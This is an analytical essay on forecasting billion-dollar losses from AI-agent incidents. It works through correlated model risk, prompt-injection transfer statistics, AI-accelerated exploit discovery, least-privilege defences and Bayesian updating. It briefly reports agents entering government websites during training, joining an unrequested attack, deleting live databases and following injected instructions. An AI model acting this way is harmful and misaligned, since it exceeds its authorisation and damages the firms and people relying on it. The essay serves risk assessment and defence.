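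Many firms build their agents on the same few models. This has little effect on the average number of firms harmed, but it can make the worst year much worse.

Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious incident in a year. If the incidents are independent, about 100 firms will have one, and the number will nearly always be between 80 and 120. If all the incidents would come from one flaw in a shared model, the average is still 100, but it consists of 99 years without any incident and one year in which all 10,000 firms are hit. The early record would probably be spotless. (These are extreme cases, and reality lies between them.)

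Firms may be less independent of one another than they appear. Fable 5.2 is available through Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so three firms with different cloud providers can depend on the same model. Choosing another developer's model only partly helps. In a public contest with 464 participants and 271,000 attempts, attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Suppliers other than the developer matter too, since all four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) took place in tests that the same outside partner had built.

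Earlier software is a fairly good guide to this danger, because email viruses and worms also depended on millions of people using the same Microsoft programs. It is a poorer guide to repair, because owners of machines infected by Code Red took weeks to install a patch that already existed, whereas the developer of a hosted model can change it for every customer. In June 2026, Anthropic removed a hidden restriction from Fable 5 within 48 hours of the model's release, after users objected, according to Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A repair that fast would mainly make incidents less severe, since fewer firms would be hit before it arrived.

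The developer first has to notice the problem, though, and a new model doesn't always remove the old one's weaknesses. Fable 5.1 passes requests that look like hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, although Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself. Central repairs also don't reach downloaded models, just as nobody could recall the deepfake tools.

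### Attackers and defenders both find flaws faster

Agents run on ordinary software, and AI is finding flaws in that software much faster. In a test by Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 already published flaws. Zvi reports in *AI #190* that in October 2026 a group used ChatGPT to build a complete attack on the Chrome browser in six days. The group claimed a $250,000 reward for reporting it, but criminals could build similar attacks for other buyers.

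Faster discovery should raise the rate of attacks at first, because attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders must repair it and distribute the repair. The later effect depends on whether the flaws run out. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, says each round of searching with Claude has left fewer and subtler bugs, but Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures. Well-maintained software may become safer after the initial rise in attacks, while cheap cameras and abandoned packages, which nobody repairs, become easier to attack.

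Anthropic restricts Mythos mainly to organizations it has verified, which gives defenders a head start, though probably a temporary one. Kurakin and colleagues list scores on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning software flaws into working attacks. Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.4%, and GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, scored 54.4%.

Hurried repairs can also do damage. Zvi's *AI #195* describes a November rise in outages that companies blamed on overload from AI or on rapid patching rather than on attacks. If the companies are right, some of the harm from AI's ability to find flaws will take the form of service failures, and a forecast that counts only break-ins will leave it out.

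### Limits on agents, and outside testers

Most firms still give agents a narrow range of work, which reduces exposure and severity. The wording of a task also affects how often attacks succeed. In banking tasks from *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user specified the task fully, and 66.7% when the user let the agent decide what to do.

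David C recommends that while an agent is handling material from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. The wholesaler's agent could then read a stranger's email, but could not open the customer list until it had finished with the message. This rule could prevent the theft even if the injection succeeded, because it doesn't depend on the model recognizing the attack.

These limits make agents less useful, so firms may loosen them as their trust in agents grows. In *AutoDojo*, a filter stopped all the standard attacks on one model, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Requiring a person to approve each step also works less well over time, because people who see constant requests stop reading them carefully, as Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) points out. Forecasters should therefore treat the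 low severity of incidents so far as partly a result of firms' caution.

Outside testing is another improvement on the past. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that three organizations, including METR and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, and that OpenAI has agreed to have evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic acknowledges that outsiders caught its recent incidents, which its own behavior tests had missed. It found the fourth break-in while assembling records for METR, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

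This openness should lower the incident rate if developers repair what the testers find. It also raises the share of incidents that become public.

### Time to learn, or a jump within two years

How much we should rely on the past depends above all on how fast AI changes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to follow the pattern of electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. In slides on the same thesis, Narayanan describes four stages: new methods, products built on them, early adoption, and the slower adaptation of people and organizations. A better model is only the first stage. According to a summary by Aalborg University, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects to take decades and existing institutions to be able to keep control.

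The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the contributors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. METR put the speedup there at about 1.9-fold, and possibly as much as threefold, according to Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. If AI speeds up AI development, progress could keep accelerating.

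Such forecasts have been unstable. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the November update but puts the chance of AI replacing the best researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

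The adoption figures give each side some support. Most firms use AI lightly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but agents started about six times as many pull requests in September as in March. The two views are also partly about different things, since a model can improve in months while a hospital takes years to adopt it. That combination could be the most dangerous for security, because criminals can use a new model without waiting for the approval process that a hospital's repairs must go through.

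If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, forecasts should rely mostly on base rates from earlier platforms. Early incidents would prompt repairs, as they did before, and the differences described above would justify moderate adjustments. If the AI Futures Project is right, the base rate applies only until the jump. None of the nine earlier cases involved software that outperformed the people securing it, so they are almost no guide to what happens afterward.

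A forecaster who is unsure can combine the two. Suppose the chance of large harm within five years is 20% without a jump and 50% with one, and the chance of a jump in that time is 40%. The combined estimate is then

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 32%

Only 12 of the 32 percentage points come from the historical record. The other 20 depend on the 50% figure, which is a guess. Changing it to 80% would raise the total to 44%. The more likely a jump seems, the wider the forecast range should be and the sooner the forecaster should revise it.

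## How should a forecaster combine adoption, incidents and base rates?

A forecaster can start from what happened on earlier platforms, adjust for what agents have done so far, and compare the result with a separate estimate based on use, incident rate and severity. For example, this method gives about a 10% chance that a single incident involving an AI agent will cause confirmed losses of at least $1 billion by the end of 2028, though several of the numbers behind that estimate are guesses.

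### Writing the question

A market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, shows how hard it is to word a forecasting question about AI harm. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* covers any single incident that an advanced AI system directly causes, and counts each death as $10 million in losses. One commenter thought the CrowdStrike failure might already count if ChatGPT had written the bug. Someone replied that they doubted AI should be blamed for code that a person had reviewed and submitted. The market's creator plans to void the bets for any year that has only borderline events.

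A forecaster also needs to define "losses". A reader of *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, which compares questions of this kind, asked whether the roughly $1 trillion effect on the tech sector when DeepSeek's model went viral would count.

Existing laws don't settle these points. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that recent AI laws in the EU, California and New York define only narrower terms such as "serious incident". An early version of New York's law had a threshold of $1 billion in damage, but the final one dropped it. There is also no agreement on when one incident ends and the next begins.

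The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) is a better model. It names the countries that count and the kinds of organization that may identify the attacker. It gives a two-hour outage and a loss of more than $1 million as examples of disruption that would qualify.

For this example, the question is: "Between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2028, will a single incident in which an AI agent took the harmful action cause confirmed direct losses of at least $1 billion?" These rules go with it:

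- The agent may have made a mistake, followed hidden instructions or worked for an attacker. Faulty code that a person reviewed and released doesn't count.
- Losses from the same error or the same attack campaign count as one incident if they begin within 30 days of each other.
- Stolen money, repairs and lost business count. Falls in share prices don't.
- The amount must appear in company accounts, a court ruling, a regulator's report or two independent loss estimates by the end of 2029.
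- Two named people who have made no forecast decide the outcome, and a third breaks a tie.

The extra year allows for slow accounting. Without it, a disaster in December 2028 would probably count as "no".

### A range for exposure

Nobody publishes total agent-hours, so the unit here is total agent use in 2026. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that spending on agent software will rise from $206.5 billion in 2026 to $376.3 billion in 2027, a factor of 1.8. If use grows at that rate for two years, it will be 1.8 units in 2027 and 3.3 units in 2028, or about five units over the two years.

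Spending is a rough guide to use because prices change, and adoption is hard to project two years ahead. A range of 1.7 to 15 times the previous year's use seems wide enough for the two-year total. The low end corresponds to use shrinking by about a tenth each year, and the high end to use more than tripling each year, which is still slower than the recent growth in agents' pull requests.

The bottom of the range could be right. Several medium and large US banks have limited how long agents may run or barred them from sensitive data and critical systems, according to ČT24's *Banky se obávají AI agentů. I svých vlastních*, citing Reuters.

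### The starting probability

The earlier tally gave a 10% to 30% chance of large harm within five years of a platform's first notable incident. This question is stricter because a single incident must cost at least $1 billion. Of the nine technologies, only email had such an incident within five years. The 2021 smart contract thefts passed $1 billion only when combined, and the earlier tally included the Mirai attack because of the outage it caused.

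With the formula used for that tally, one case in nine gives an estimate of 18%, which falls to 7% after the same correction for selective memory. A forecaster could reasonably start at 10% for five years. With the same chance each year, that becomes

1 − 0.9^(2/5) ≈ 4%

for the two years 2027 and 2028. Even this may be generous, since the cost of the ILOVEYOU worm was one research firm's estimate, which would not satisfy the rules above.

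### Updating a rate

When both incidents and exposure are available, the Gamma-Poisson rule combines them with an earlier estimate. It treats incidents as independent events (a Poisson process) and describes uncertainty about their rate with a gamma distribution. The forecaster expresses the earlier estimate as if it were data, namely *a* incidents in *b* units of exposure. After observing *N* incidents in *E* units,

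new estimate = (*a* + *N*)/(*b* + *E*)

Suppose experience with similar software suggests 2 incidents per million agent-days, and the forecaster gives this the weight of 2 incidents in 1 million agent-days. Firms then report 10 incidents in 10 million agent-days. The new estimate is 12 incidents in 11 million, or 1.09 per million. The 90% range narrows from 0.4–4.7 per million to 0.6–1.7. (The figures are invented.)

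The result depends on the weight the forecaster gives the earlier estimate, as well as on its value. If the forecaster had given it as much weight as an observed 20 incidents in 10 million agent-days, adding the same reports would have produced 30 incidents in 20 million agent-days, or 1.5 per million.

Forecasters should also give old data less weight when developers replace the model. Halving the weight, for example, means counting 12 incidents in 11 million agent-days as 6 in 5.5 million. The estimate stays at 1.09 incidents per million agent-days, but its uncertainty range widens and new reports will change the estimate more.

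The rule fails if people start searching harder for incidents partway through. In September 2026, the known number of agent incidents jumped to at least tens of thousands, most without known harm, according to an Axios report relayed in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026). Reviews had uncovered these incidents, so adding them to an older count would make the rate seem to rise sharply.

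### Updating on a single incident

Most news about agents consists of one incident with no exposure figure. The right tool here is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the incident was in two possible futures:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the incident in a high-harm future ÷ its chance in a low-harm future)

In this example, a high-harm future is one in which the $1 billion incident happens by the end of 2028. A probability of 4% means odds of 4 to 96. The chances below are judgments, and each concerns an event in 2027:

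| Event in 2027 | Chance in low-harm future | Chance in high-harm future | Ratio | 4% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a company's live database | 90% | 99% | 1.1 | 4.4% |
| One agent incident costs a confirmed $100 million | 15% | 60% | 4 | 14% |
| An attack spreads by itself between office agents at hundreds of firms and makes payments | 3% | 30% | 10 | 29% |

The deletion would make headlines, as the PocketOS case did, but it should barely change a forecast, because such cases will occur whether or not a disaster is coming. The attack on office agents has a large likelihood ratio because it would be surprising in a low-harm future. It would show that attackers can get money from agents, that the attack works without anyone's help, and that one weakness exposes many firms.

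Ten more deletions don't justify multiplying the odds by 1.1 ten times, which would raise them by a factor of 2.6. After the first few, we should expect more in either future, so each new one has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

A year without a major incident is also evidence. If no agent incident costs $100 million in 2027, the likelihood ratio is 40% to 85%, or 0.47, and the 4% probability falls to about 2%.

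The incidents so far justify a modest increase in the estimate, from 4% to about 8%. The base rate comes from platforms that had already had a notable incident, so it already accounts for ordinary leaks and deletions. Two incidents involving agents were less expected. Malware spread through the configuration files of coding assistants, and hundreds of agents joined an attack nobody had asked for. A combined likelihood ratio of 2 seems fair for these, since the malware did limited known damage and the attack happened in a test.

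### Multiplying through

The second estimate uses exposure, rate and severity. It starts from incidents that cost at least $1 million, because smaller ones are too poorly recorded to count.

| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent incidents in 2026 that cost at least $1 million | 1.25 | 5 | 20 |
| Use in 2027–28, as a multiple of 2026 | 1.7 | 5 | 15 |
| Incidents per unit of use, compared with 2026 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
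| Chance that such an incident costs at least $1 billion | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The first row is a guess, because sources give an amount for hardly any incident. The third assumes that better models and safeguards halve the rate, but allows it to rise by half if attackers become more active. The last row uses tail exponents between about 0.9 and 0.6, with the 0.74 from insurance claims in the middle. Multiplying the central values gives the expected number of $1 billion incidents:

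5 × 5 × 0.5 × 0.006 = 0.075

The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.075), or 7%.

Multiplying all the low values and then all the high ones would give a range from 0.0007 to 8, which is far too wide. All four guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by that much. If the errors are independent, the forecaster can combine them by adding the squares of their logarithms. The first factor could be wrong by a factor of 4 either way and the others by a factor of 3, so the product could be wrong by

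e^√((ln 4)² + 3 × (ln 3)²) ≈ 10.5

The 90% range for the expected number is then 0.007 to 0.8, which puts the chance of at least one such incident between 0.7% and 55%. If the logarithm of each input follows a bell curve, the chance averaged over the whole range is 14%. This is twice the 7% from the central values, because high values raise the average more than low values reduce it. Use and severity could also rise together, which would raise the average further.

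The two methods give 8% and 14%, and neither deserves much more trust than the other. Their average is 11%, so "about 10%" is a fair forecast. Someone who expects AI to outperform human experts before 2028 should give a higher probability, because neither method accounts for such a jump in capability.

One outcome can't show whether the 10% forecast was right, so the forecaster should also predict the number of smaller losses, which will reveal errors sooner. With the same central values, the forecaster would expect about 0.4 agent incidents costing at least $100 million in the two years, and 2.3 costing at least $10 million.

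The forecaster can use the same factors to revise the forecast. The central values imply about 4.5 incidents of at least $1 million in 2027. Suppose there are 12. If the original estimate is given the same weight as 2.5 incidents observed over one unit of use, where a unit is the amount of use in 2026, the Gamma-Poisson rule gives a new rate of (2.5 + 12)/(1 + 1.8), or 5.2 incidents per unit. This is about double the original rate, and it raises the central estimate for 2028 alone from 5% to 10%.

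### Published forecasts that analysts can't lose

Consulting and research firms publish many forecasts about agents, but few are specific enough to be proved wrong. Gartner predicted in May 2026 that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps "identified only after production incidents occur." This forecast is too vague to score, because Gartner didn't specify whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year, or whether the 40% is a share of all enterprises or only of those with agents. The banks' new limits could be demotions, but they followed incidents in AI companies' tests rather than failures in the banks' own operations, so it's unclear whether they would count.

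Gartner has also reworded a forecast that isn't due yet. The 2024 version, reported in Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back to* (2024), was that 25% of enterprise breaches would be traceable to the abuse of AI agents by 2028. In June 2026, Gartner described breaches through "agent-based attack surfaces" caused by poor machine identities and missing controls. A breach in which a thief uses an agent's stolen password might count under the second wording but not the first, so anyone who scores the forecast will first have to choose a version.

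Gartner's April 2026 forecasts are better because they include starting values. Gartner expects 15% of companies' generative AI applications to have at least one major security incident a year by 2029, up from 3% in 2025. It also expects 25% to have at least five minor incidents a year by 2028, up from 9%. If incidents occur independently and at the same rate in every application, the first forecast implies 5.3 times as many major incidents per application. The second implies only about 1.4 times as many minor ones, even though the percentage of applications affected almost triples. Both are rates per application, so they could rise because people use each application more. The announcement doesn't define "major" or "minor".

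The research firm Forrester made the clearest forecast for 2026. In *Predictions 2026*, it predicted that an agentic AI deployment would cause a public breach and lead to employee dismissals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester* (2025) describes it as a publicly disclosed data breach.

The breach half of the prediction has probably come true. The data exposure at Meta in March seems to fit, though the company denies that anyone mishandled user data. Two other cases fit less well. OpenAI's agents entered Australian government websites during internal training and evaluation, not in deployment, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The agent described in Townsend's *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (2026) seems to have belonged to an attacker.

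The predicted dismissals have not happened. An Indian startup did fire a developer after AI-generated code broke its live system (OECD, *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup*, 2026), but that was an outage rather than a breach. OpenAI fired three researchers, but for mishandling sensitive information (Information Age, *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data*). With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the forecast as written has not come true, although its more important half has. Forrester reviewed its predictions in a July webinar, which costs $300 to watch.

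Experian predicted that in 2026 AI agents "may overtake human error as the leading cause of data breaches," according to Claims Journal (2026). The forecast can't be proved wrong, because any outcome is consistent with "may".

Forrester expects an AI-generated bug to cause a global outage across several industries in 2027, according to IT-Online's *In 2027, AI could account for 20% of all business tech spend* (2026). This prediction would be scorable if Forrester specified how long the outage must last and who must establish that AI wrote the bug. None of these firms gave a probability, so even a clear result will be weak evidence of how well they judge risk.

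### Forecasts with probabilities

Forecasting tournaments do give probabilities, which makes it possible to use the Brier score:

score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Three relevant questions have closed, all with the answer no. The RAND Forecasting Initiative crowd ended at 4% for a disruptive AI-enabled attack by a state before July 2026, a score of 0.0016. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd ended at 0.5% on *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), which was about an AI cyberattack before 2025, and at 0.4% on *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (Metaculus, 2023), which had the same deadline.

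These scores are excellent but prove little. They come from forecasts made just before the questions closed, when most of the uncertainty had gone. Even if each event had had a 30% chance, none of the three would have happened about a third of the time.

Two Manifold forecasts resolve on December 31, 2026. In October 2025, traders gave a 25% chance to a $1 billion AI incident by then. In May 2026, they gave the same chance to a loss-of-control incident causing more than $100 million in damage in 2026 (*Will there be an AI loss of control incident*). No known incident comes close to either threshold. If that holds, each forecast will have a Brier score of 0.06, and both will look somewhat too high.

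The first market also gave 54% for the end of 2028. If 2026 ends without a qualifying incident, those prices imply a chance of (54 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 39%, for the next two years, almost four times the estimate here. Part of the gap comes from the wording, since the market covers all advanced AI and 100 deaths would be enough. The market also had only 71 traders, and small markets can give inconsistent probabilities. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* found one set of markets that gave a higher chance to an AI disaster killing 10,000 people than to one killing 1,000.

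Experts disagree just as widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts put a quarter of that chance, about 16%, before 2032. Metaculus users gave an 80% chance of an AI malfunction that kills 100 people or costs $1 billion before 2032.

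A third group sounds far more alarmed. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about AI risks from 2025 to 2030, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those risks were independent, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely. They surely aren't, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also counts intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. Still, asking about risks one at a time tends to imply a combined probability that few people would accept if asked about it directly.

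The Forecasting Research Institute's cybercrime forecast will be the easiest to score, because the FBI publishes reported losses. These were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The total includes every kind of online fraud, though, so it provides little evidence about agents in particular.

### Indicators to watch

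Each indicator should be tied to one factor, so that the forecaster knows which number to change. Some of the most visible news bears only on how incidents are reported. OpenAI learned in August that its model had got into the Australian Medicare statistics in June, but did not tell the government until September 10, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company has since promised immediate notice. If other companies do the same, recorded incidents will rise even if no more incidents occur.

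Prices on criminal markets may give earlier warning than incident counts. The security company TrendAI expects criminals to treat AI logins as a separate class of stolen goods, and to price hacked systems by the AI access they provide by the end of 2027, according to IT-Online's *Security threats to look out for in 2027* (2026). Rising prices would suggest that attackers have found a way to profit.

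| Indicator | Factor | What should change the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that agents start; spending on agents | exposure | growth above threefold a year, or a fall |
| Firms that shorten agents' running time or remove their access | exposure and severity | limits that last more than a few months |
| Unsanctioned actions per 100,000 runs | incident rate | a change under the same definition and the same search effort |
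| Success of the strongest attackers against the newest models | incident rate | a rise over two model generations in a row |
| Price of stolen AI logins | incident rate, through more attacks | a lasting rise |
| Weeks from an incident to its disclosure | share reported | a shorter delay, which calls for scaling new counts down |
| Largest payment an agent can make without approval | severity | common limits above $1 million |
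| Faulty automatic updates that reach many firms | severity | one that an agent released without review |
| Confirmed agent losses above $10 million | rate and severity together | more than two in 2027 |

The forecaster should write down in advance how much each kind of evidence will change the forecast. Otherwise a dramatic story about a deleted database will tend to move the forecast more than a table of payment limits, although the limits matter more to the risk of a billion-dollar loss.
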